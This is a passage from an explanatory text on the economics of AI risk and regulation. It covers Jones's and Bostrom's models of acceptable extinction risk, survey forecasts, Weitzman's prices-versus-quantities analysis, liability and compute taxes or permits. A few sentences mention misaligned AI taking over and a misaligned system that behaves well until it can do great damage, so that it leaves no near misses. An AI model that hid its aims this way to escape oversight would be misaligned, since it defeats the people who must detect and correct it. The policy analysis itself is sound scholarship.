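People who accept all of the theory above can still disagree about whether to restrict AI, because the theory needs four inputs that it does not supply: the probability of a catastrophe, its size, the benefit that a restriction gives up, and how to weigh lives, consumption and people not yet born when measuring welfare. The first three are matters of fact, even if nobody knows them, but the last is partly a value judgement. People who agree on the facts can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about a restriction.

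(In the earlier examples, *p* was the probability that a single system is misaligned. The probabilities below concern a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, usually extinction.)

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), reduces the problem to a single decision about how many years, *T*, society should run an AI. The AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* while it runs, and kills everyone with probability *δ* in each year of use. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), and if it does, people consume *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) for ever afterwards.

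Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. Running the AI slightly longer brings extra consumption worth *g*·*c*·*u*′(*c*) and an added risk of losing everything, which costs *δ*·*u*(*c*). So it pays to continue as long as

*u*(*c*) / (*c*·*u*′(*c*)) < *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth at an annual risk of 1%, the right side is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

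How rich that is depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When *γ* is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and with Jones's figures the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it, so unlimited wealth could add only a sixth of what that person would lose by dying.

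If the annual risk is 1% and *γ* is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, for a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk. With *γ* at 3, it is 2.4 years, with a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the right side of the condition drops to 5, below today's value of a year of life, and society should not run the AI at all for any of these values of *γ*. Jones describes these annual risks as "completely made up", and the answer is very sensitive to them. With *γ* at 1, doubling the annual risk cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero.

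### Longer lives and future people

Jones also has a richer model, in which society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI, and adoption carries a single immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adoption would still be worthwhile.

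| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When welfare has a ceiling, infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth, but longer lives are worth far more. Jones attributes this to the fact that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units. Both change the chance of being alive, so the benefit of a lower death rate does not shrink as people get richer. At *γ* = 2, halving mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk from about 5% to 29%. The dispute over acceptable risk is therefore largely about how much AI would improve medicine.

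Giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it if AI also reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In this version the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives that growth enormous weight. Jones also gives a simpler case in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a utilitarian who gives no weight to when people live would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for it.

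These results depend on the assumption that society must adopt the AI now or never. If society could adopt the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, a planner who cares about the distant future would wait, because ten years is a trivial part of that future. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had searched for the best pause incorrectly, and in some cases pausing is better than not pausing.

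The acceptable risk also varies between people. A poor person gains more from extra consumption than a rich person does, and so has more reason to accept the risk. A single national or global limit will therefore be too strict for some people and too loose for others, even if they all agree on how dangerous AI is.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will arrive, rather than asking whether to adopt it, and calculates how much income people should give up to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. This figure doesn't take future generations into account.

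How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. If people devote a share *s* of their income to reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%.

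The full model's baseline assumes a 1% probability that AI would cause extinction after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%, and the best share averaged 8.1%.

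In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, an initial risk of 0.1% is low enough to make any spending wasteful. The least certain input is how effective the spending is, for which Jones had to assume a value. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though nobody has shown that this was the right amount.

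A restriction also gives up money for safety, so the same dollar values for reducing the risk of death apply to it. If a rule cost the United States 1% of a year's output, or about $850 per person, it would break even by cutting each person's risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, a little under one in ten thousand. That is a low bar for a modest rule. The bar may be higher for a long delay, which could give up much more than 1% of output.

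### Deaths that AI might prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would forgo very large benefits. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and argues that the technology might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and he counts only people who are alive now.

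The simplest version compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. With it, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. This number depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. A reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years changes less. Bostrom takes a typical degree of it from health economics, and applying that to undiscounted years lowers the limit only to about 93%.

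The threshold compares launching now with never launching, so to find the best delay, Bostrom adds safety research that lowers *x* by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. With the same rate of progress, it is 9.4 years at an initial risk of 50% and zero at 5%. Very fast research shortens the best delay because the work is soon done, while very slow research usually makes waiting pointless. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real.

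Discounting future years at 3% makes a very long life less attractive and lengthens the best delay in the 20% case to 2.6 years. Also assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good brings the best delay back to zero. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and denies that the models by themselves support any particular policy.

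Bostrom's model overstates the deaths during a delay of a year or two by a factor of about three, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. He sets that chance at one in 40 to get an average of 40 remaining years. In a world of about eight billion people, that would mean some 200 million deaths a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to 62 million. Death rates rise steeply with age, so most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die next year. The overstatement is smaller for delays of several decades.

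Most of the replies concerned ethics. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader objected that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out as a result. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the perspective as a complete view, but considers it one component of a more plausible one. Some readers defended it, arguing that most people and governments do care mainly about those already alive.

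Adding up expected life-years also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones's models do the same, though Jones remarks that many people would reject this equivalence and accept less risk of extinction. Rejecting it is reasonable, because extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. The person who decides when to launch may therefore weigh the risk quite differently from the public that bears it. If better safety techniques make selfish actors willing to launch earlier, spreading those techniques may not reduce the overall danger.

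### What the probability estimates measure

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to near certainty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat catastrophe as nearly certain if superintelligence is built. The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because different people were asked about different events.

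The largest survey of AI researchers is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who in 2023 questioned more than 2,500 people with publications in leading AI outlets. Jones reports that the median probability they gave for AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10%. The 10% median came from a narrower question, which counted only catastrophes due to a failure to control advanced AI, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the difference suggests that wording alone can move the median by several points. Being an expert in building AI also does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on society.

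In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on shorter-term questions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. This figure is not directly comparable with an estimate of extinction risk, because a takeover need not kill everyone.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% in a full-speed takeoff, where AI systems rapidly improve their successors and nobody slows the process down. Someone could accept this conditional probability and still think catastrophe unlikely overall, because takeoff may not happen or governments may intervene.

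A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower figures. Forecasters chosen for their past accuracy gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% among the forecasters and 12% among the specialists. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. These surveys and forecasts from 2022 and 2023 predate the systems and incidents of 2026.

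Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider numerical estimates of extinction risk too poorly grounded to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects spread over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, access limits and liability, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict development.

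People who see AI as an ordinary technology expect both a lower probability of catastrophe and a smaller benefit. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to only 3%, Jones's formula with *γ* at 2 and unchanged mortality would justify an extinction risk of no more than 1.5%. AI with such modest benefits is therefore worth having only if its risks are also small. Equally, people who expect AI to end ageing can't consistently assume that it will be too weak to be dangerous.

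Policymakers need to know how much a given restriction would change the probability, and none of these estimates measures that. A researcher may answer 5% because she expects governments to step in before things go wrong, so her low estimate is not an argument against intervention. Likewise, an estimate of 75% does not support a restriction that would leave the risk at 75%.

How much the spread of risk estimates matters depends on what one values. In Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching, launching is better whether the risk is 0.38% or 75%, and stops being better only above 97%. In Jones's model with *γ* at 2, 10% growth and unchanged mortality, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, which is below the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10%.

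### A break-even calculation for one year's delay

Suppose that launching a powerful AI now would cause extinction with probability *x*, and that launching it a year later would do so with probability *x*′. How large must the reduction in risk, *x* − *x*′, be to justify the year's delay?

On Bostrom's values, only the life-years of people now alive count. If a share *d* of them dies during the year, the delay breaks even when

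(1 − *x*) · 1,400 = 1 + (1 − *d*)(1 − *x*′) · 1,400,

where the 1 on the right is roughly the year that people live while they wait. The required cut is a little less than *d*(1 − *x*), the share of people who die waiting and whom a launch would have saved. With Bostrom's constant death rate *d* is about 2.5%, and with actual deaths it is about 0.76%.

The other set of values is Jones's, with *γ* at 2. Under these values, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and does not lengthen lives, so a delay means losing one year of fast growth. The table gives the required cut in percentage points.

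| Risk if launched now | Bostrom's values | Bostrom's values, actual deaths | Jones's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.6 | none |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 | none |

If the initial risk is 5%, a year of safety work would have to remove almost half of it to justify the delay on Bostrom's values, about an eighth on his values with actual deaths, and a fiftieth on Jones's values. At 1%, Bostrom's values require a cut larger than the whole risk, so a full year's delay can't be worthwhile. "None" means that the delay is worthwhile even if the launch gets no safer, because at that level of risk a year of ordinary life before the launch is worth more than a year of faster growth after it. If AI also halves mortality, the required cut on Jones's values at 5% rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. That is close to Bostrom's figure with actual deaths,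 even though Jones assumes lives of 200 years and Bostrom 1,400.

If future people count, a much smaller reduction in existential risk is enough to justify a delay. Suppose a successful launch opens a future of a million equally good years, and later years count as much as earlier ones. A year's delay then loses about a millionth of the total value, and cutting the risk by 0.0001 percentage points would make up for it. Bostrom made this kind of argument in 2003, in a paper that differs from his other one mainly in whose lives it counts. He noted that from an impersonal standpoint even very long delays can be worth accepting if they reduce existential risk.

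All of these figures assume that a one-year restriction delays all of AI's benefits by a year. Most proposed restrictions would delay less, since hospitals and laboratories could keep using the systems they already have. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much growth and capability would be lost if frontier training stopped while companies kept fine-tuning existing models and building better tools around them. He had not seen a great analysis of the question. If existing systems could deliver half of the medical gains on the original schedule, both the benefit lost to the delay and the reduction in risk needed to justify it would roughly halve.

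### Fat tails and deep uncertainty

The calculations so far treat catastrophe as one event of known size, but the harm could range from a costly accident to extinction. A distribution of harm has a fat tail when the probability of very large losses falls slowly as their size increases. Suppose the chance that the loss exceeds *x* is 1/√*x*, for *x* of at least 1. If nothing worse than 100 can happen, the expected loss is 19. If the worst possible loss is 10,000, the expected loss is 199, and if it is a million, the expected loss is 1,999. The expected loss therefore depends mainly on the worst possible loss, which is the hardest to estimate from experience with smaller losses.

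The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, with climate change in mind, that such a tail can make the expected loss infinite. A society that took this literally would give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger slightly. William Nordhaus replied that the result needs special assumptions, including a welfare measure that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones's welfare measure does the same, but the catastrophe in his models is death, which he assigns a value of zero. People now alive can therefore lose no more from extinction than the value of their remaining lives. That loss is immense but finite, so it is a poor reason for a restriction if extinction is unlikely enough.

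The loss is open-ended only if future people count without limit, and expected value can then support almost any restriction. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a rule that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average. But nobody could tell that rule from one that raised the probability by the same amount, for instance by delaying a defence against engineered pandemics. The same arithmetic can therefore support the opposite policy equally well. Ng called this lack of evidence about whether a rule raises or lowers the risk informational poverty. The objection does not apply in the same way to a proposal to cut the risk by two percentage points, if it has a stated mechanism and some evidence that it works.

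A further problem is deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on a probability distribution at all. One could average their estimates, but the result depends almost entirely on whose estimates are included and how much weight each gets. An even mix of 0.38% and 75%, for example, gives about 38%, which is about half the pessimists' estimate.

One decision rule that doesn't require probabilities is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. This rules out any technology that could conceivably cause extinction, but also any restriction that could conceivably lead to a war over enforcement or to permanent tyranny, both of which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause might go wrong. The rule gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case.

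Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. Suppose that in Jones's now-or-never choice *γ* is 2, AI brings no gain in lifespan, and the true risk is either 0.38% or 75%. Adopting AI when the risk is 75% loses about 16 times as much welfare as refusing it when the risk is 0.38%, so the rule favours refusal. If outcomes are measured in Bostrom's life-years, the rule favours adoption, which is the better choice at either risk and so carries no regret. Using the rule doesn't require choosing a probability, but it still requires deciding how much a longer life is worth and whose lives to count.

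## Limits, taxes and liability compared

Most proposals for restraining the most capable AI would set limits, whereas the textbook remedy for harm to others is a tax. The tax equals the damage from one more unit of the harmful activity, and each company decides how much of the activity it is willing to pay for.

If the regulator knew every cost and harm, a cap and a tax would work equally well. In the earlier example, a developer left alone picks a scale of 10, and the best cap is 8.57. A tax of 1.43 per unit of scale makes the developer stop at the same point. The tax is below the marginal expected harm of 3.43 because each unit also brings outsiders a benefit of 2. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), started from this equivalence and concluded that one instrument can be better than the other only when the regulator lacks information. He thought economists' general preference for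 prices had little support in theory, and pointed out that companies almost never run their own departments by setting internal prices. Setting a price for flights would also be a poor way to organise an emergency airlift, because the organiser could not be sure how many planes would come.

### Weitzman's formula

Let *r* be the amount by which a developer cuts its scale below a fixed reference level. The cut's benefit, *B*(*r*), is the harm it avoids minus any spillovers it gives up, and its cost, *C*(*r*), is the developer's lost profit. The regulator can order the cut at which expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, or set a tax equal to that marginal cost. It has to commit to one before anyone knows the true cost.

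Suppose restraint then turns out to cost *ε* more per unit than the regulator expected. Under a limit, the developer's scale stays the same. Under a tax, the developer cuts back less, by *ε*/*C*″, where *C*″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of restraint rises. Part of this is welcome, because restraint has turned out to be expensive: easing off is worth *ε* per unit at first, or *ε*²/*C*″ in all. But as the developer eases off, the marginal cost of restraint falls and the marginal harm rises, which takes back (*C*″ − *B*″)·*ε*²/(2*C*″²). Here *B*″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit of restraint changes. It is negative when the first cuts avoid the most harm. Subtracting, and averaging over the possible values of *ε*, gives

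Δ = *σ*²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + *σ*²/(2*C*″).

Δ is the expected welfare from the best tax minus the expected welfare from the best limit, and *σ*² is the variance of *ε*, which measures the regulator's uncertainty about the marginal cost. The tax is better when *C*″ is larger than −*B*″, that is, when the marginal cost of restraint changes faster with scale than the marginal harm does. The formula is exact if both marginal curves are straight lines and approximate otherwise.

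In the running example, *C*″ is 1 and *B*″ is −0.4. Suppose the developer's marginal gain is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than the regulator expects, so *σ*² is 1. The formula then gives Δ = 0.3 in favour of the tax. If the gain is high, the taxed developer expands from 8.57 to 9.57. The extra unit is worth 3.93 to the developer and outsiders together and causes expected harm of 3.63. A cap of 8.57 would have prevented this expansion and lost the net gain of 0.3.

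Now suppose that the system is harmless up to a scale of 7.43, after which the marginal expected harm rises by 3 per unit. It still equals 3.43 at a scale of 8.57, so the best cap and the best tax are unchanged, but *B*″ is now −3 and Δ is −1. If the gain is high, the taxed developer again expands to 9.57, and the extra unit is worth 3.93 but causes harm of 4.93, a net loss of 1. If the gain is low, the taxed developer cuts back to 7.57, which also loses 1 because the cut avoids little harm. The cap is therefore better whether the regulator has underestimated or overestimated the gain.

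A tax is better when the cost of compliance is the main unknown and marginal harm is nearly constant. People sometimes leave out the second condition when they summarise the result, but *σ*² multiplies both terms, so it affects how much the choice of instrument matters and not which instrument is better. When marginal harm is nearly constant, the regulator knows the right price at any scale. Only the cost is left to discover, and the developer does that by responding to the tax. Uncertainty about the harm itself drops out of the formula because the developer doesn't respond to it under either instrument.

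Uncertainty about harm does affect the choice between a tax and a cap if the developer's gains and the harms rise together, which seems likely for AI. A new training method may make scale both more profitable and more dangerous, and a taxed developer would then expand just when it should not. In the first numerical case, the cap becomes the better instrument if a change that raises the marginal gain by 1 also raises the marginal harm by more than 0.3.

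The number of developers matters too. A tax shifts activity towards the companies that gain most from it, which a fixed limit on each company cannot do. In the second case, if harm depends on the developers' combined scale, four developers with unrelated costs would be enough to make the tax better. If the correlation between their costs is a third or more, no number of developers would be enough. The correlation is probably high, because only a few companies build the most capable systems and they use similar methods and chips. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that governments whose pollution affects one another can each follow the original rule when their uncertainties are independent. AI may not meet that condition, again because the developers are few and similar.

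A regulator may not know the slopes either. Weitzman thought this uncertainty favoured limits, because a badly chosen tax can go disastrously wrong in more situations than a badly chosen limit can. A tax does very badly when harm rises extremely steeply, or when the marginal cost of restraint is almost flat, so that a small error in the rate greatly changes how much the developer holds back.

### Not knowing who causes the harm

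Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected in 2002 that comparisons like Weitzman's put the tax at a disadvantage by giving it a single rate. A tax whose rate rises with scale, in line with the harm, could do better than either a single-rate tax or a quantity limit. Kang (2026), in a paper also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, lets the regulator use any schedule of charges and finds that a quantity limit is still best under one kind of ignorance.

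In Kang's model, the regulator knows how demand varies across users and the average harm per unit, *μ*. It does not know whether the users who want the most cause more or less harm per unit than the rest. Kang assumes that supply is competitive at a constant cost, each user's harm is proportional to the amount used, and each user's charge depends only on their own consumption. The regulator ranks policies by their worst possible result.

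Suppose three companies want 2, 5 and 10 units of computing, and the harm per unit averages 1 across them. If all three are equally dangerous, total harm is 17. In the worst case, the largest company causes all the harm, at 3 per unit, and the total is 30. Cutting the middle company's use by one unit leaves the worst case at 30, while cutting the largest company's use by one unit lowers it to 27. The best policy is therefore a ceiling, with no charge on anyone below it. The regulator should lower the ceiling until the value lost by lowering it one more unit, averaged over all users, equals *μ*.

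If the regulator knows that those who want the most tend to cause less harm per unit, the worst case is that everyone causes the same harm per unit, and a uniform tax of *μ* is best. In AI, those who want the most could plausibly cause either less or more harm per unit. The largest developers employ the most safety researchers, but they also build the systems that are hardest to verify.

Kang's model assumes that each user's marginal harm is constant, the case where Weitzman's rule most strongly favours a tax. Kang still recommends a ceiling, because the regulator does not know whose use is dangerous and a single tax rate cannot allow for that. If the regulator knows an upper bound on anyone's harm per unit, the best policy is less strict than a ceiling. Kang works this out for beneficial activities, where the best policy becomes a subsidy with two rates. By the same reasoning, the best policy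 for a harmful activity would be a tax with a low rate up to a threshold and a high rate above it. The higher the bound, the more the upper rate works like a ban on further use.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI. It assumes many small users whose demand officials can estimate from past purchases, whereas a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. It also leaves out the probability of the worst case, which some regulators would want to consider.

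### A developer who knows more and wants to go further

Both models assume that the developer's own discoveries do not reveal the harm. In practice, a company learns about a system's dangers while building it and need not share what it learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer who learns privately and who, at any given level of confidence that the technology is safe, wants to take it further than the regulator would. Development is irreversible, and the regulator announces in advance what the developer must pay at each level of development where it might stop. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether there is anything to learn, so it looks for the payment schedule with the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

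That schedule is a fixed entry fee, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard quota on how far development may go. The quota maximises the combined expected payoff of the developer and the regulator, given their initial beliefs. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from developing up to the quota without learning anything. Information can only improve the developer's prospects, so the developer still agrees to take part.

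Once the developer has paid, it owes the same amount wherever it stops below the quota, so it stops early only if it has learned something discouraging. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make it stop would have made the regulator stop too. But if the charge rises with development, the developer may stop just before a level at which a large extra payment falls due, even when the regulator would have preferred it to go on.

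The quota guards against a developer who is slightly too confident. Suppose a developer gains 1 per unit of scale if the technology is good and loses 1 per unit if it is harmful. If the developer is 51% confident that the technology is good, it will expand without limit. Suppose society has the same gains and losses, but also loses 0.1 times the square of the scale if the technology is harmful. At the same 51% confidence, society's expected payoff is −4.7 at a scale of 10 and −488 at a scale of 100.

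Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, with no regulation or with a constant tax rate, the worst way for the developer to learn is through the absence of disasters. Bad news could arrive at any moment, and every stretch without it makes the developer just confident enough to continue. They consider this a natural pattern for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. When the developer learns this way and may continue indefinitely, the regulator's losses can be unlimited. A tax that rises steeply enough also prevents unlimited losses, so the protection comes from making further development prohibitively expensive at some point, whatever legal form the rule takes.

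The regulator can adjust the quota as it learns more, but only in response to its own evidence and not the developer's confidence, because it cannot tell justified confidence from slight overconfidence. The fee is harder to implement because the regulator must know how much the developer expects to gain. If the regulator knows only a range for this gain, combining a fee with a quota is still the best option, with the fee set low enough for the least profitable case. The model includes only one developer, so it does not account for rivals who might continue after that developer stops.

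### Liability

Under a liability rule, the regulator would not have to judge systems in advance. Developers would pay for the harm their systems cause, so each would decide how much care to take based on what it knows about the risk. This works fairly well for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

If a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of its assets, or $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's expected payment by only $250 million, so the developer will not take it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the catastrophe kills everyone or brings down the courts, nobody collects even the $50 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that harms may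 come to light only in the distant future, so the threat of payment has little effect on present decisions. In their model, limited payments after the fact narrow but do not close the gap between the developer's interests and society's.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied to these objections by proposing two additions to ordinary liability, the first of which is mandatory insurance. An insurer collects its premium before any harm occurs and risks its own money, so it has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. If the law required $200 billion of cover in the example, a fair premium would be $2 billion, four times what the developer expected to pay without insurance but only a fifth of the expected harm. No insurer could cover the whole range of possible losses. Insurers also have no better test for alignment than regulators do, and if a developer's premium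 does not fall when it takes more care, the insurance gives it no reason to do so.

Weil's other addition is a penalty for near misses, smaller incidents that could have turned into catastrophes. If a developer's chance of a near miss is 10% and its chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.1%, a penalty of $10 billion for each near miss makes its expected payment equal to the expected harm. A large company could pay that, and courts could collect it before a catastrophe that might stop them from working. For the largest harms, however, the penalty would be more than any company could pay. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the penalty at the same probabilities would be $800 trillion. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which is itself in dispute, and heavy penalties would encourage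 companies to hide incidents. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could do great damage would produce no near misses to penalize.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mention a simpler device, a deposit that the developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, but the incentive is no larger than the deposit. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reduce liability instead. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify their safety practices in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That exchange makes sense only if the certifiers can tell good practices from bad ones.

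Liability therefore suits harms that victims can prove and that a company can pay for. For catastrophic risks, it can supplement limits but not replace them.

### Three designs for compute

Most practical schemes tax or limit compute, and the next section considers how closely compute tracks danger. The designs differ in what officials must observe and who pays.

| Design | What officials must observe | Who bears most of the cost |
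|---|---|---|
| Tax on compute | The total operations of every taxpayer | Everyone who uses compute, in proportion to use, and their customers |
| Tradable compute permits | Each company's use, and the permits it holds and trades | Companies that need more than their allocation |
| Cap on research compute, with a progressive tax below it | How much of each company's compute goes to research, and the size of its largest training runs | The few largest developers |

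A tax could probably start soonest. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments can use their existing tax offices and professional accountants instead of designing a new system of oversight. But a tax requires a running total for every taxpayer, while a limit requires only a yes-or-no check. Weitzman noted that this difference alone can justify choosing a limit where continuous measurement is expensive.

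People also disagree about what to tax. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, rather than compute. If a company halves the computing it needs for 1,000 tokens, its compute tax halves even though its model displaces as much human work as before. This is a good reason to tax tokens if the aim is to make up for lost jobs. But a token tax has the wrong target for reducing the risk of catastrophe, because it taxes the use of weak and strong models alike.

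A fixed-rate compute tax may fail to prevent a catastrophe because companies willing to pay it can carry on, and it deters them less as AI becomes more profitable. The companies willing to pay most may also be the ones doing the most dangerous work, in which case Kang's analysis favours a ceiling.

Tradable permits fix total use and let companies trade shares of it. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system to make AI more efficient and cut its emissions, and they describe two common ways to hand out free permits. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fraction of its past use, say 90%. This favors the companies that used the most before the scheme began, and new entrants have to buy permits. Under benchmarking, a company's permits rise with its output, at a rate set by the performance of efficient producers. This encourages efficiency, but the total grows with output, so benchmarking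 would not work as a cap on compute. An auction avoids both problems and raises money, but it costs companies more.

Trading carbon dioxide permits is harmless because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the danger from compute can depend on how much one developer holds. Suppose two developers hold permits for 10 units each, and a single system becomes dangerous above 15. If one sells 6 permits to the other, the total stays at 20, but the buyer now has 16 and can build the dangerous system. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows more generally that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes, and that trading is never the best choice when the benefits of restricting each good are independent. A scheme could forbid any company to hold more than 15 permits, but its safety would then depend on a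 hard cap.

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, rejects permits for the same reason and proposes combining caps with a tax. A hard cap would limit each company's yearly compute for research and development. Companies would pay a tax on compute use below the cap, which would rise with use and start at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one large model. The scheme targets research because final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, by one estimate for one laboratory in one year, and much of the rest goes into finding better methods. The hard caps are for dangers that appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. That division follows Weitzman's logic, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's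 result counts against the tax, because a rising charge below the limit can influence when a developer stops.

Customers would hardly notice such a scheme at first, because it does not tax the use of existing models. Like any fixed ceiling, it would help smaller companies catch up, and felipecalerof concedes that this would make some risks worse.

The main weakness of a research cap is that research compute is hard to measure. Unlike a training run, which is one large job, research is spread over thousands of small ones, including failed experiments and the production of artificial training data. Officials could estimate a company's research compute by subtracting what it uses to serve customers from the total it owns, but a company could report research as serving customers, or split itself into several firms with a cap each. The training-run cap is partly a safeguard against this, since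 a very large run is harder to disguise. Companies could also earn a higher research cap by submitting a safety case that the regulator approves. This would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety, but the regulator would again have to judge whether a system is safe.

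## Compute thresholds and compute caps

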